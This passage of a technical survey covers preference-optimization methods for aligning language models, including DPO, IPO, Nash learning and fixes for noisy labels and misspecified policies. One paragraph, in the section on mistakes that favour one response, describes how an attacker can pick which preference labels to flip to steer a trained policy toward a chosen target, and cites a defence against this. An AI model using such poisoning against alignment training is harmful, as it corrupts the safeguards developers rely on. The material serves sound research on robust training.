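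Shirali and colleagues prove that, when there are more than three types, any consistent loss that depends on the responses only through the policy and the reference model must ignore every split vote. A likely reason lies in the probability of each voting pattern. Apart from a factor shared by all patterns, this probability is e raised to the sum of the reward differences of the types that chose A. For a unanimous vote, that sum is either zero or the total for all types. For a split vote, the sum depends on which types chose A, so it can be very different for populations with the same average. A loss that gave weight to split votes would therefore have a minimum that depended on more than the average.

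The unanimous loss was tested on Llama-3-8B with three simulated annotator types, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. Its implicit reward agreed with the true average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for DPO on anonymous votes. But to build the training data, new votes were drawn on each pair until the types agreed. The experiment supports the claim about what the loss estimates, but it doesn't account for the extra votes that were collected and discarded.

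A developer who gives up direct training can use every preference pair. The developer trains a separate reward model for each annotator type, relabels the dataset using the models' average reward, and then runs ordinary DPO on it. This requires knowing the annotator types.

### Distortion

A policy can miss the best average reward by a little or a lot. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss with *distortion*, a concept from voting theory. It is the average utility of the best available policy divided by the average utility of the policy that a method learns, for the worst possible population. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a person chooses y over y′ with probability

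σ(k · (u(y) − u(y′))),

where k measures how sharply choices follow utility. (Gölz and colleagues write β for k, but it is not the β of DPO.) On this scale, the two-group example has k = 10, and the average utilities are 0.12 for A and 0.4 for B. A method that always returns A does 3.3 times worse than possible.

Some distortion is inevitable with one comparison per person. Suppose a small minority gives utility 1 to one special response and 0 to all others, while everyone else gives a tiny utility to every response except the special one. The minority can be just large enough that every comparison splits 50–50. The votes then contain no information about which response is special, but its average utility is higher than that of the others by a factor of

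(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)).

This factor is the slope of the logistic curve at zero, where the majority's mild preferences lie, divided by the curve's average slope from zero to k, which applies to the minority's strong preference. When there are many responses, guessing almost never finds the special one, so no method can guarantee a distortion below this factor. If a person would choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, k is about 4.6 and the factor is 2.34.

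*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Munos and colleagues introduced, achieves exactly this factor. It treats training as a game between two policies, each rewarded for producing the response that annotators prefer. At equilibrium, the policy wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every other policy within the same KL limit, including the one with the highest average utility. Bounding the logistic curve by straight lines shows that a policy must have at least 1/2.34 of that opponent's average utility to win at least half of their comparisons (for k = 4.6).

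RLHF and DPO have the same distortion in this analysis, and their guarantees are weaker. The table gives approximate values for large k.

| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit | With a KL limit and correlated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | k/2 | k/2 | k/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | Between k and k²/4 | Can grow exponentially with k | No upper bound |

The exponential growth comes from a mismatch between the responses in the dataset and those the policy can produce. Suppose k = 10 and there are three responses, D, E and F. For 99% of people, the responses have utilities of 0.1, 0 and 1, respectively. For the other 1%, E has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. If F makes up 99% of the sampled responses and D and E share the rest, almost all comparisons involving D or E are against F. D wins 0.5% of its comparisons with F and E wins 1%, so E receives the higher reward.

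That error does no harm if the policy can produce F. But if the reference model almost never produces F, and the KL limit prevents much change, the policy is left with D and E. It shifts probability to E, even though E's average utility is 0.01 and D's is about 0.1. A mild version of this mismatch is plausible whenever a developer trains a weak model on comparisons between a stronger model's responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses come from the reference model itself.

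When both responses in a pair are drawn independently from μ, the distortion of RLHF is at least bounded for each k. If the choice of one response affects the choice of the other, no such bound exists. Chatbot Arena, for example, deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the optimal guarantee to many overlapping groups at once, for systems that know which groups a user belongs to and can vary their answers accordingly. They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

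### Majorities as the aim

Nash learning targets a policy that no other policy beats in a vote, which is a reasonable aim for someone who treats each comparison as a vote. It does not estimate average utility, although it has the best possible worst-case guarantee for it. In the two-group example, Nash learning without a KL limit always returns A, because 53% of votes favour A.

When majorities form a cycle, as with A, B and C in the earlier example, the Nash policy produces A and B 40% of the time each and C 20% of the time, whereas a policy that maximizes a single reward with no KL penalty produces only the top response. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if there are no ties, Nash learning without a KL penalty mixes responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. It also shows that under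 a standard model of random rankings, with a fixed number of at least three annotators, the chance of a Condorcet winner approaches zero as the number of responses grows.

They present this as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it does so only when no response wins every vote. A response that wins every vote, even with just 51%, gets all the probability. Such winners are probably more common in practice than under the model, because real annotators share standards that random rankings leave out.

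Nash learning has other drawbacks. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that preparing for the worst opponent is more pessimistic than maximizing a reward, and may be the wrong aim for a generative model. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) points out that, if a reward exists, a model that learns each pair separately uses the data less efficiently than a reward model, which can use every comparison involving a response to estimate its score. In a simple example with K responses, the upper bound on the pairwise model's error is larger by a factor of order √K when both models get the same number of labels.

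### Can rewards be compared between people?

Shirali and colleagues argue for maximizing average reward because comparisons don't determine the level of each annotator type's rewards. Suppose a developer instead wants to maximize the reward of the worst-off type. Adding 100 to all of one type's rewards changes no votes, but it can change which type is worst off, and so which response is best. Under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards avoids this problem. Equal weights are the natural choice because any others would need a justification.

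These rewards measure only how consistently people choose. In the two-group example, a reward difference of 10 means that members of the second group choose B 99.995% of the time. They may care deeply about the answer, or they may follow a simple rule such as always picking the shorter one. Members of the first group may have more at stake but find the judgement harder. Averaging the two groups' rewards assumes that the same strength of feeling produces the same consistency in everyone. Even repeated votes by known people cannot test that assumption, because they show only how consistent each person is.

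In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use the time people take to decide as a second signal of preference. In their psychological model, a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold, so stronger preferences lead to faster choices. They prove that one anonymous choice from each person, together with its response time, is enough to estimate the average reward difference. To compare people, however, the method still has to assume that everyone has the same threshold, which is equivalent to assuming the same sharpness of choice.

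Even if developers could measure intensity, they might not want to count it in full. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that average win rates give too little weight to the students who need the Pell Grant, but that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Shirali and colleagues, who favour the average, consider the choice of weights a social and policy question and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. They also advise against treating any trained policy as a statement of what a population wants, even when its estimate of the average reward is consistent.

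## What do noisy or one-off labels do to the estimate?

Annotators also make mistakes: they misread a response, click the wrong button or hurry. Unlike genuine disagreement, a mistake says nothing about what anyone prefers. Suppose that mistakes reverse each vote with probability ε, whatever the pair. The first response then wins with probability

(1 − ε)η + ε(1 − η) = (1 − 2ε)η + ε.

At a label-flip rate of ε = 0.2, a 90% preference looks like 74% and a 60% preference looks like 56%. The flips multiply each preference's distance from 50% by 1 − 2ε = 0.6.

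IPO's target is proportional to η − ½, so flipping 20% of the labels also multiplies its gaps by 0.6. This has exactly the same effect as raising β from 0.1 to 0.167, so a developer who tunes β may correct for the flipped labels without knowing about them.

DPO's log-odds shrink proportionally more for stronger preferences. They fall from 0.405 to 0.241 (59% of the original) for the 60% preference, and from 2.197 to 1.046 (48%) for the 90% preference. Observed preferences cannot exceed 80%, so the log-odds cannot exceed 1.39, however large the true difference in reward.

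As a result, the data don't fit the Bradley–Terry model even when the annotators follow it. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 4, 3 and 0. After the flips, A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 77% of the time. From those rates, the model predicts that A beats C 86% of the time, but the actual rate is 79%. The flips also make DPO's target depend on the sampling distribution. With equal sampling, DPO estimates a reward gap of 0.45 between A and B and 1.06 between B and C, instead of 1 and 3. If C makes up 80% of the sampled responses and A and B 10% each, the estimated gaps are 0.22 and 1.16.

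Flipping each label with the same probability ε turns each average win rate w into (1 − 2ε)w + ε, which preserves the ranking for any ε below one half. DPO and IPO rank by average win rate, so they still put A, B and C in the right order.

Short training also offers some protection. Near h = 0, flips multiply the average update by 1 − 2ε without changing its direction, for any smooth loss. Im and Li (2025) analysed this early phase for DPO, IPO and SLiC in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* They prove that if the model's internal representations separate the two kinds of example well, errors on clean pairs stay near zero until ε is close to one half. For poorly separated data, the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², up to logarithmic factors.

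They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements about two behaviours. Accuracy held up at higher flip rates for "willingness to make acausal trades" than for "desire to remove safety precautions", where the two classes were much closer together in the model's representation. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each gap, so these experiments do not measure how much the gaps shrank.

### Mistakes that favour one response

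The ranking is less reliable when the error rate depends on the pair. Suppose A is a long technical answer, and annotators mislabel 30% of the comparisons that involve it and none of the others. A beats B 59% of the time and C 69% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. With equal sampling, the average win rates are 60% for A and 62% for B, so DPO and IPO both rank B first, even though every error rate is below one half and the majority preference in every pair is still correct.

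Labeling errors that are more common in one direction than the other can be equivalent to flipping every label with the same probability. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers such errors. Suppose annotators always choose the first response shown when it is better, but also choose it 40% of the time when the second is better. If the order is random, this is equivalent to flipping every label with probability 0.2.

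In the paper's motivating example, an annotator favours GPT-4's responses over GPT-3's wherever they appear on the screen, so shuffling the order does not remove this bias. If 45% of careful annotators would prefer the GPT-4 response, and 40% of the votes against it flip, it wins 67% of the time in the data. These flips change the majority, which uniform flips at a rate below one half cannot do.

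An attacker can choose which labels to flip. When the policy's log-probabilities are linear in its parameters, up to normalization, flipping a label changes DPO's gradient by an amount that does not depend on the current parameters. The attacker can therefore add up the effects of many flips in advance and steer the policy toward a chosen target. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose removing or down-weighting the pairs with the greatest impact.

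### Correcting for a known flip rate

*Conservative DPO*, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, applies label smoothing. Write L(h) for the DPO loss on a recorded choice. The conservative loss is

(1 − ε) · L(h) + ε · L(−h).

It treats each recorded vote as having a further chance ε of being reversed. If the data already contain flips, this shrinks the preferences a second time, which makes the policy more cautious but moves the target further from the clean log-odds.

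Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, change the sign of the second term and rescale:

[(1 − ε) · L(h) − ε · L(−h)] / (1 − 2ε).

Suppose the correct label would give a loss of L(h) and the wrong label L(−h). With probability 1 − ε the label is right and the numerator is (1 − ε)L(h) − εL(−h). With probability ε it is wrong and the numerator is (1 − ε)L(−h) − εL(h). On average, the L(−h) terms cancel and (1 − 2ε)L(h) remains, so dividing by 1 − 2ε gives the clean loss. *Robust DPO* therefore has the same target as DPO on clean data, whether or not a reward fits the preferences.

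The table gives the targets for βh on a single pair when ε = 0.2.

| Loss and labels | η = 0.6 | η = 0.9 | η = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| DPO, flipped | 0.24 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| Conservative DPO, flipped | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Robust DPO, flipped | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 |

The same correction applies to other losses. For IPO, expanding the squares shows that the correction amounts to replacing β with (1 − 2ε)β, so tuning β can have the same effect.

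A third option is to include the flips in the model of the vote and minimize −log[(1 − ε)σ(βh) + εσ(−βh)]. On each pair, this loss is smallest where (1 − 2ε)σ(βh) + ε equals the observed preference, which happens at σ(βh) = η. The loss therefore has the correct target for each pair, although Chowdhury and colleagues call it biased because its average differs from the clean DPO loss.

In the bounds that Chowdhury and colleagues prove, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO on clean labels, which is 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4. It also needs the right value of ε. If the true flip rate is 0.1 but the developer assumes 0.2, a 90% preference appears as 82% in the labels, and the correction turns that into 103%. The loss then keeps falling without limit as the gap grows.

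Nishimori and colleagues avoid the need to know ε by using symmetric losses, for which ℓ(h) + ℓ(−h) is constant. One is the sigmoid loss, σ(−βh). Uniform flips multiply the average of such a loss by 1 − 2ε and add a constant, so the minimizer doesn't change. However, the sigmoid loss doesn't recover the strength of the preference. Like KTO's loss, it keeps falling as h grows in the majority's favor, however narrow the majority. It withstands flips because its minimizer doesn't depend on the size of the majority, which flips distort. They prove that ordering the rewards correctly is enough for a policy to earn a higher average reward than the reference model, though that is not a demanding standard.

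In an experiment on movie reviews, Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels and scored the trained models' reviews with a sentiment classifier. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO trained on the flipped labels had an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. The other methods trained on the flipped labels scored 0.90 (SLiC), 0.88 (DPO), 0.83 (conservative DPO) and 0.82 (IPO). This was an easy case for the correction, because the researchers knew ε exactly and had kept only pairs with a clear difference in reward.

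### Guessing which labels are wrong

A global flip rate treats every label alike. Other methods use the policy being trained to assess individual labels. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) divides each pair's loss among three possibilities (the label is right, reversed or a tie), based on how far the policy's gap agrees with the label. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each label a weight between 0 and 1. At 1 the label counts fully, at ½ it is ignored, and at 0 it is reversed. A penalty keeps the weight at 1 unless the policy contradicts the label.

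Such methods can mistake a genuine minority vote for an error. Suppose 10% of labels flip and the true rewards are known. A vote against the higher-reward response has a 69% chance of being a flip if the reward gap is 3, but only a 23% chance if the gap is 1. At a gap of 1, the other 77% of these votes are genuine, and reversing them would make the majority look larger than it is.

Luo and colleagues prove a related limit for comparisons with one vote each. Identifying every flipped label among n comparisons is possible if all reward gaps exceed log n by a small factor, but impossible if flips are as common as correct labels and a fixed share of the pairs have gaps below some constant. For 20,000 comparisons, log n is 9.9. A gap that large corresponds to 99.995% agreement, which few real comparisons reach.

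They also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons with randomly flipped labels. The table shows how often a separate reward model scored each policy's responses higher than those of a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels.

| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
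| Robust DPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The first three rows fit the theory. Conservative DPO, which shrinks preferences twice, does worse than DPO. Robust DPO does better than DPO but cannot match the results from clean labels with the same number of comparisons. When 30% of labels are flipped, the bound suggests that it would need about six times as many.

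The last two rows are harder to explain by error detection. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance, yet its win rate hardly changed. Reliability-weighted DPO targeted flipped pairs better, with 26% to 51% of its total correction on them, but performed about the same. Both methods also beat DPO when no pairs were flipped. UltraFeedback's own errors may account for part of this. The rest of the benefit probably comes from restraining DPO on all kinds of pairs and has little to do with finding errors.

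When a dataset records who gave each label, a method can estimate each annotator's reliability. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) alternates between two steps. The first computes the probability that each label is correct, given the policy's prediction and the annotator's current reliability. The second trains the policy with those probabilities as weights and sets each annotator's reliability to the average probability across their labels.

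Votes on a single pair cannot separate annotator reliability from preference. If the first response wins 74% of the votes, annotators may be 80% reliable with η = 0.9, 90% reliable with η = 0.8, or perfect with η = 0.74. Only the pattern of votes across many pairs can distinguish these cases. Cao and colleagues prove that the reliability estimates converge to the truth, but they assume that the policy already predicts the clean preferences perfectly, which is the hard part.

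In the paper's experiments on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators, the method raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7% to 41.1% for a Llama 3 model and from 28.8% to 31.8% for a Mistral model. The gain was larger on a dataset without annotator identities, from 28.5% to 35.5%, but it depended on starting the reliability estimate at 0.9; three other starting values gave 30.9% to 31.4%.

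Cao and colleagues also apply the method to IPO, where it raised the Llama model's score from 43.6% to 48.3%. But their construction turns any loss into a probability by applying the logistic function to the difference between the losses for the two possible votes. For IPO that difference is 2h/β, so the new method's target is h = (β/2) · log-odds. It no longer estimates average win rates, and a larger β now moves the policy further. The comparison with ordinary IPO therefore mixes a correction for noise with a change of target. (Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the objective can change for losses of this kind.)

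### One label per pair

Many datasets contain only one vote per pair, so a 60–40 preference looks unanimous for whichever response got the vote. DPO's loss on the pair, log(1 + e^(−βh)), has no minimum and keeps falling toward zero as the gap h grows.

Repeated votes are not the only thing that can stop this. If comparisons link all the responses, and each response has its own free score, DPO has a finite minimum exactly when every way of splitting the responses into two groups leaves each group with at least one win over the other. A response that never wins violates this condition, and so training pushes its probability toward zero. More generally, the loss has no finite minimum whenever some setting of the model can order every pair as labelled. (In a linear model, gradient descent then keeps enlarging the weights, and their direction approaches the one with the widest margin.)

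Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, study the extreme case in which no response appears in more than one pair. A policy minimizes DPO's loss if it gives every rejected response a probability of zero and every chosen response any probability above zero. Such a policy can make the chosen responses extremely unlikely and put nearly all of its probability on text that appears nowhere in the dataset.

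For example, suppose A has beaten B once, the reference model produces each 1% of the time, and β = 0.1. A policy that raises A's probability to 50% and leaves B's at 1% has a loss of 0.52. A policy that cuts A's probability to one in 10,000 and B's to one in a trillion has a loss of only 0.15, although it almost never gives the answer the annotator chose. Changing β affects only how quickly training approaches such solutions.

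Fisch and colleagues also analyse a toy model that generates each word independently. If the chosen response is "the answer is yes" and the rejected one is "the answer is no", DPO makes the chosen response less likely and shifts probability toward "yes yes yes yes", because "yes" is the only word in the chosen response that isn't in the rejected one.

Real language models share parameters across prompts and responses, so votes on similar pairs can act somewhat like repeated votes on one pair. One-off labels can carry information about the strength of a preference only because of this sharing. Training for only an epoch or two also keeps the gaps from growing far. How well parameter sharing and short training limit the gaps depends on the model and the training schedule, neither of which appears in the loss.

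The corrections for flips behave very differently here. With a single label, conservative DPO has a finite target, βh = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 at ε = 0.1. It is the same for every pair, so it keeps the gap under control without measuring the strength of the preference. Robust DPO makes the problem worse. Chowdhury and colleagues show that its gradient weight exceeds DPO's by ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.125 at ε = 0.1. On a single label, the push never fades and the loss falls without limit. (Their guarantees assume bounded parameters, which prevents this.)

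*Soft labels* also give DPO a finite target. They replace the single vote with a better estimate of the preference probability η, which might come from several annotators or an AI judge. If the soft label replaces 1 − ε in conservative DPO, the method converges to that label's log-odds.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) argues that fitting preferences accurately can hurt. In a synthetic test with 100 possible actions, conservative DPO fitted the preferences well, but its most probable action had a low reward. DPO moved more probability to high-reward actions. This result is largely due to the test's β of 1, at which a common but poor action can remain the most likely even when the rewards are accurate.

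### IPO's fixed lead

On a single label, IPO's loss is smallest when the gap h is 1/(2β). At β = 0.1, that gap is 5, so one vote multiplies the winner's odds against the loser by e⁵, or about 148. If people prefer one response to another 60–40 and the pair is labeled only once, IPO's estimate of the gap is 5 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. The average is 1, which equals IPO's target of (0.6 − ½)/0.1, so a single vote gives an unbiased but very noisy estimate. DPO's estimate from a single vote is infinite, whichever response wins.

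IPO uses the same target lead for every comparison, so when responses appear in several comparisons, an extra vote for a response can lower its estimated odds. Suppose the dataset contains one vote for A over B and one for B over C. IPO puts A ahead of B by 5 and B ahead of C by 5, so A leads C by 10. If we add a vote for A over C, the target lead for that pair is also 5. No set of scores meets all three targets, and the loss is lowest when A leads B by 3.33, B leads C by 3.33 and A leads C by 6.67. A's odds against C, relative to the reference model, fall from about 22,000 to 1 to about 790 to 1.

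Fisch and colleagues prove that, in general, the gap between the best and worst of n responses in a chain is (n − 1)/(2β). Adding every implied comparison reduces it to (n − 1)/(nβ). With ten responses and β = 0.1, the gap falls from 45 to 9. They regard this as a flaw, since extra evidence that A beats C ought to increase confidence in A.

The gap between A and C shrinks from 10 to 6.67 because IPO estimates average win rates. This is a flaw if the gap is supposed to measure confidence. With all three comparisons in the dataset, the win rates of A, B and C are 83%, 50% and 17%, counting each response's comparison with itself as half a win. The difference between A's and C's win rates, divided by β, is 6.67, as the formula for IPO's target requires. The gap of 10 came from a chain in which A was never compared with C, so the responses were not compared with the same mix of alternatives. Adding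 implied comparisons to enlarge a dataset is therefore risky, because it changes what IPO estimates.

### Distilling a reward model

Fisch and colleagues propose bringing back the separate reward model that DPO removed. The developer first fits a reward model r̂ to the votes and then trains the policy to minimize

(r̂(x,y₁) − r̂(x,y₂) − βh)².

This method, *reward-model distillation*, sets the target for βh to the difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses, which is always finite. Since r̂ gives each response one score, the targets never conflict, and a flexible enough policy can match them all under any sampling distribution that covers every response. If r̂ is the true reward, that policy is optimal for the KL-regularized objective.

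r̂ has to come from the same votes, and a reward model trained for long enough on one-off labels will exaggerate its gaps just as DPO does. Using a reward model still helps because a developer can regularize it, stop its training early or use a larger network for it, and can score as many unlabelled pairs as needed.

A second proposal penalizes the KL divergence from the policy to the reference model, with the average taken over the reference model's responses. This penalty grows without limit as the policy's probability for a response that the reference model produces approaches zero. In a simplified analysis of a single comparison, adding the penalty to DPO gives a finite gap that does not depend on the strength of the preference, much as in IPO.

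Fisch and colleagues tested a different weakness, bias in how the pairs are selected. They relabelled a summarization dataset with an "oracle" reward model, then selected 30,000 pairs so that the longer summary won anywhere from 20% to 80% of the time. Every label agreed with the oracle, but a model trained on the selected pairs could learn a false rule about length. When longer summaries won half the time or less, all the versions with distillation achieved a higher oracle reward than DPO and IPO. On a dialogue dataset without this bias, the version that distilled from several reward models beat DPO in 49.7% of comparisons and lost 46.9%. Distillation helped most when the choice of pairs was misleading, and these results do not establish how much it helps against random flips or one-off votes.

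## What if the model cannot represent the true reward?

DPO replaces the reward of a response with β log(π/π_ref). For every reward there is a policy that makes this substitution exact, but a given language model may not be able to represent that policy. The derivation treats the policy as a table with a separate entry for each response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible 100-token responses. A model with 8 billion parameters cannot set their probabilities independently, so making one response more likely changes the probabilities of many others.

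A policy that cannot express the true reward can cause trouble even when annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the data are unlimited. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO then converges to the expressible reward closest to the true one. Closeness is measured as it was for preferences that fit no reward, so the pairs that the dataset compares most often count the most. Here a reward does fit the preferences, so the triangle-curl of Wills and colleagues is zero, but the policy cannot express that reward.

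### One parameter for three responses

In the example that Gopalan and colleagues use, responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and produces the responses in the proportions

e^θ : e^(−θ) : 1.

Training starts from θ = 0, where A, B and C are equally likely. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely relative to C, by the same factor. Lowering θ does the opposite. Matching the rewards would require making both A and B more likely relative to C, which this policy cannot do.

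Let β = 1. The policy's implicit reward gaps are θ for A over C, −θ for B over C and 2θ for A over B, while the true gaps are 1, 2 and −1. Fitting θ to only one kind of comparison would give 1 for A with C, −2 for B with C and −½ for A with B. DPO fits a single θ to all three kinds, so its estimate is a compromise that depends on how many comparisons of each kind there are.

Suppose that 50 of every 60 comparisons are between A and C, five are between A and B, and five are between B and C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A beats C 73% of the time, C beats B 12% of the time and A beats B 27% of the time. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives

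50 · (σ(θ) − 0.73) + 5 · (σ(θ) − 0.12) + 10 · (σ(2θ) − 0.27) = 0.

The last weight is 10 because the gap between A and B changes twice as fast as θ. The solution is θ = 0.40. The policy now produces A 47% of the time, C 32% and B 21%, even though B is the best response. Average reward falls from 2 to 1.90, and collecting more comparisons in the same proportions cannot raise it.

The table compares this policy with others of the same form. The last column is the objective that RLHF maximizes.

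| Policy | Share of A | Share of B | Average reward | Reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 33% | 33% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DPO, uneven counts | 47% | 21% | 1.90 | 1.84 |
| DPO, equal counts | 21% | 48% | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| AuxDPO, either set of counts | 19% | 51% | 2.20 | 2.12 |
| Best available (θ ≈ −1) | 9% | 66% | 2.42 | 2.15 |

RLHF with an accurate reward model would find the policy in the last row. It could never do worse than the starting policy, which scores 2 on the objective. DPO can, because fitting the votes closely does not guarantee a high reward. IPO also fails here, though it moves the policy less. With the uneven counts and the same β, it converges to θ = 0.10.

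A developer would get these uneven counts by drawing both responses from a source that produces A and C ten times as often as B. When the pairs come from the reference model instead, the counts are equal and DPO favours B. The general reason is that DPO reduces to a least-squares fit when the reward gaps are small, because the logistic curve is then nearly straight. If the pairs also come from the reference model and β is large, that fit gives the same policy as RLHF, however few parameters the policy has. So most of DPO's error in this example comes from combining a limited policy with pairs drawn from another source, as developers commonly do when they train on public datasets.

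### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose to fix the problem by giving the loss somewhere else to put the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. Their method, *AuxDPO*, adds an adjustable offset δ(x,y) to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset and trains the offsets together with the policy. Without a restriction, the offsets could explain all the votes and leave the policy nothing to learn. AuxDPO therefore requires that

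average of δ(x,y) · ∇log π_ref(y|x) = 0,

where the average runs over the reference model's responses and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. For large β, this condition picks out exactly those changes to the reward that would not change RLHF's policy.

In the example, the condition requires A and B to have the same offset. With θ = −½, the policy's implicit rewards for A, B and C are −½, ½ and 0, up to a shared constant. Adding an offset of 1.5 to both A and B gives 1, 2 and 0, which have the right gaps. These values fit all the votes perfectly, so the counts no longer affect the result. At β = 1, the resulting policy is still some way from the best available one, because AuxDPO relies on an approximation that is accurate only when β is large and the policy stays close to its starting point.

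A real language model has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, so the gradients for different responses are generally linearly independent. The only offsets that satisfy the condition exactly on the dataset are then all zero, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues instead impose the condition as a penalty on each batch and add a second term that keeps the offsets away from zero. Their experiments with large models therefore test a looser method than the one in the theorem. This method also needs more memory than DPO, reserving 81 GiB rather than 26 GiB on most processors with an 8-billion-parameter model.

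AuxDPO still beat DPO in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data that Gopalan and colleagues tested. They trained three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and measured accuracy as how often each model scored the chosen response above the rejected one. The gains were largest when they trained on UltraFeedback and tested on another dataset, RewardBench 2. There DPO changed accuracy by +14%, +14% and −8% relative to the untrained models, while AuxDPO changed it by +32%, +43% and +18%.

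The 8-billion-parameter Llama model also answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. It got 25.4% right before training. After training on UltraFeedback, it got 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on pairs made from MMLU-Pro itself, it got 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

It is less clear whether AuxDPO does better for the stated reason. If limited capacity were the whole problem, its lead should shrink as training adjusts more of the model. Gopalan and colleagues varied the share of trainable parameters and report that AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO when they trained only the last layer or a small add-on, which fits the explanation. But AuxDPO also kept a clear lead when they trained every parameter. And nobody knows the true reward behind these datasets, so the experiments cannot show how much of it the policies could not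 represent.

### A one-pair counterexample

Gopalan and colleagues study the exact minimum of the loss. Mohri and Zhong ask whether a limited model whose loss is close to the minimum must at least rank responses well. They look for an *H-consistency bound*, where H is the set of models that training can produce. Such a bound limits how much worse a model ranks responses than the best model in H, given how far the model's loss is above the lowest loss in H. A useful bound approaches zero as this excess loss does.

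They prove that no useful bound exists for any continuous loss that never rises as the chosen response's lead grows, provided H meets three conditions. For every pair, some model in H must rank it correctly. H must include a model that scores all responses equally, which for DPO is the reference model. And however small a gap one names, there must be a pair of responses whose scores differ by less than that in every model in H. The proof needs only one pair:

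1. Choose two responses so similar that |βh| is below 0.01 in every model in H. Let the dataset contain only this pair, and let every annotator prefer the second response.
2. Some model in H ranks the pair correctly, so the lowest possible ranking error is zero. The lowest possible DPO loss is at least log(1 + e^(−0.01)), or about 0.688.
3. The reference model has h = 0 and a loss of log 2, about 0.693. Its excess loss is at most 0.005. If a tie counts as choosing the first response, its ranking error is 100%.
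4. Repeat with ever more similar responses. The excess loss approaches zero and the error stays at 100%, so any bound that holds for every dataset must allow a 100% error at any excess loss.

The proof does not depend on how ties count, because a model that very slightly favors the first response would work just as well.

This is compatible with the consistency of the logistic loss, and in particular with the bound of Wills and colleagues, by which the shortfall in accuracy is at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss. Both results hold for this pair because they use different baselines for excess loss. Wills and colleagues measure it from the lowest loss that any function could reach, which is zero when annotators are unanimous. The reference model's excess loss is then 0.693, and the bound allows a shortfall of up to 118%, so it rules out nothing. The bound is informative only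 when the model can get close to the unrestricted minimum, and no model in H can do that here.

The counterexample also needs annotators to agree unanimously about two responses to which the model can only assign nearly equal rewards. Suppose instead that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and H contains the annotators' true reward. If no model in H can separate the two responses' rewards by more than 0.01, the true rewards also differ by at most 0.01, and at most 50.25% of annotators prefer the same response. Ranking this pair wrongly then lowers accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Mohri and Zhong prove that, under these assumptions, the lowest loss in H equals the unrestricted minimum, so the ordinary bound applies. The theorem matters in practice only where a tiny change in the text, such as a missing "not" or a wrong digit, matters a great deal to people but can barely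 change the model's reward.

The third condition requires the gap to be small in every model in H at once. Mohri and Zhong argue that language models meet it because they are continuous functions, but continuity doesn't guarantee this. If training can scale up a model's outputs without limit, it can enlarge any gap that isn't exactly zero, and the condition fails. The theorem therefore applies to models with bounded weights, which may fairly describe short fine-tuning. For models that can scale their outputs, Mohri and Zhong prove that driving the DPO loss to zero does produce the correct order if the dataset is finite, the labels are unanimous and some model orders every pair correctly. It also drives the gaps to infinity, as with one-off labels.

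None of this shows that DPO misranks ordinary data, where such pairs are a small part of the total.

### Margins that depend on meaning

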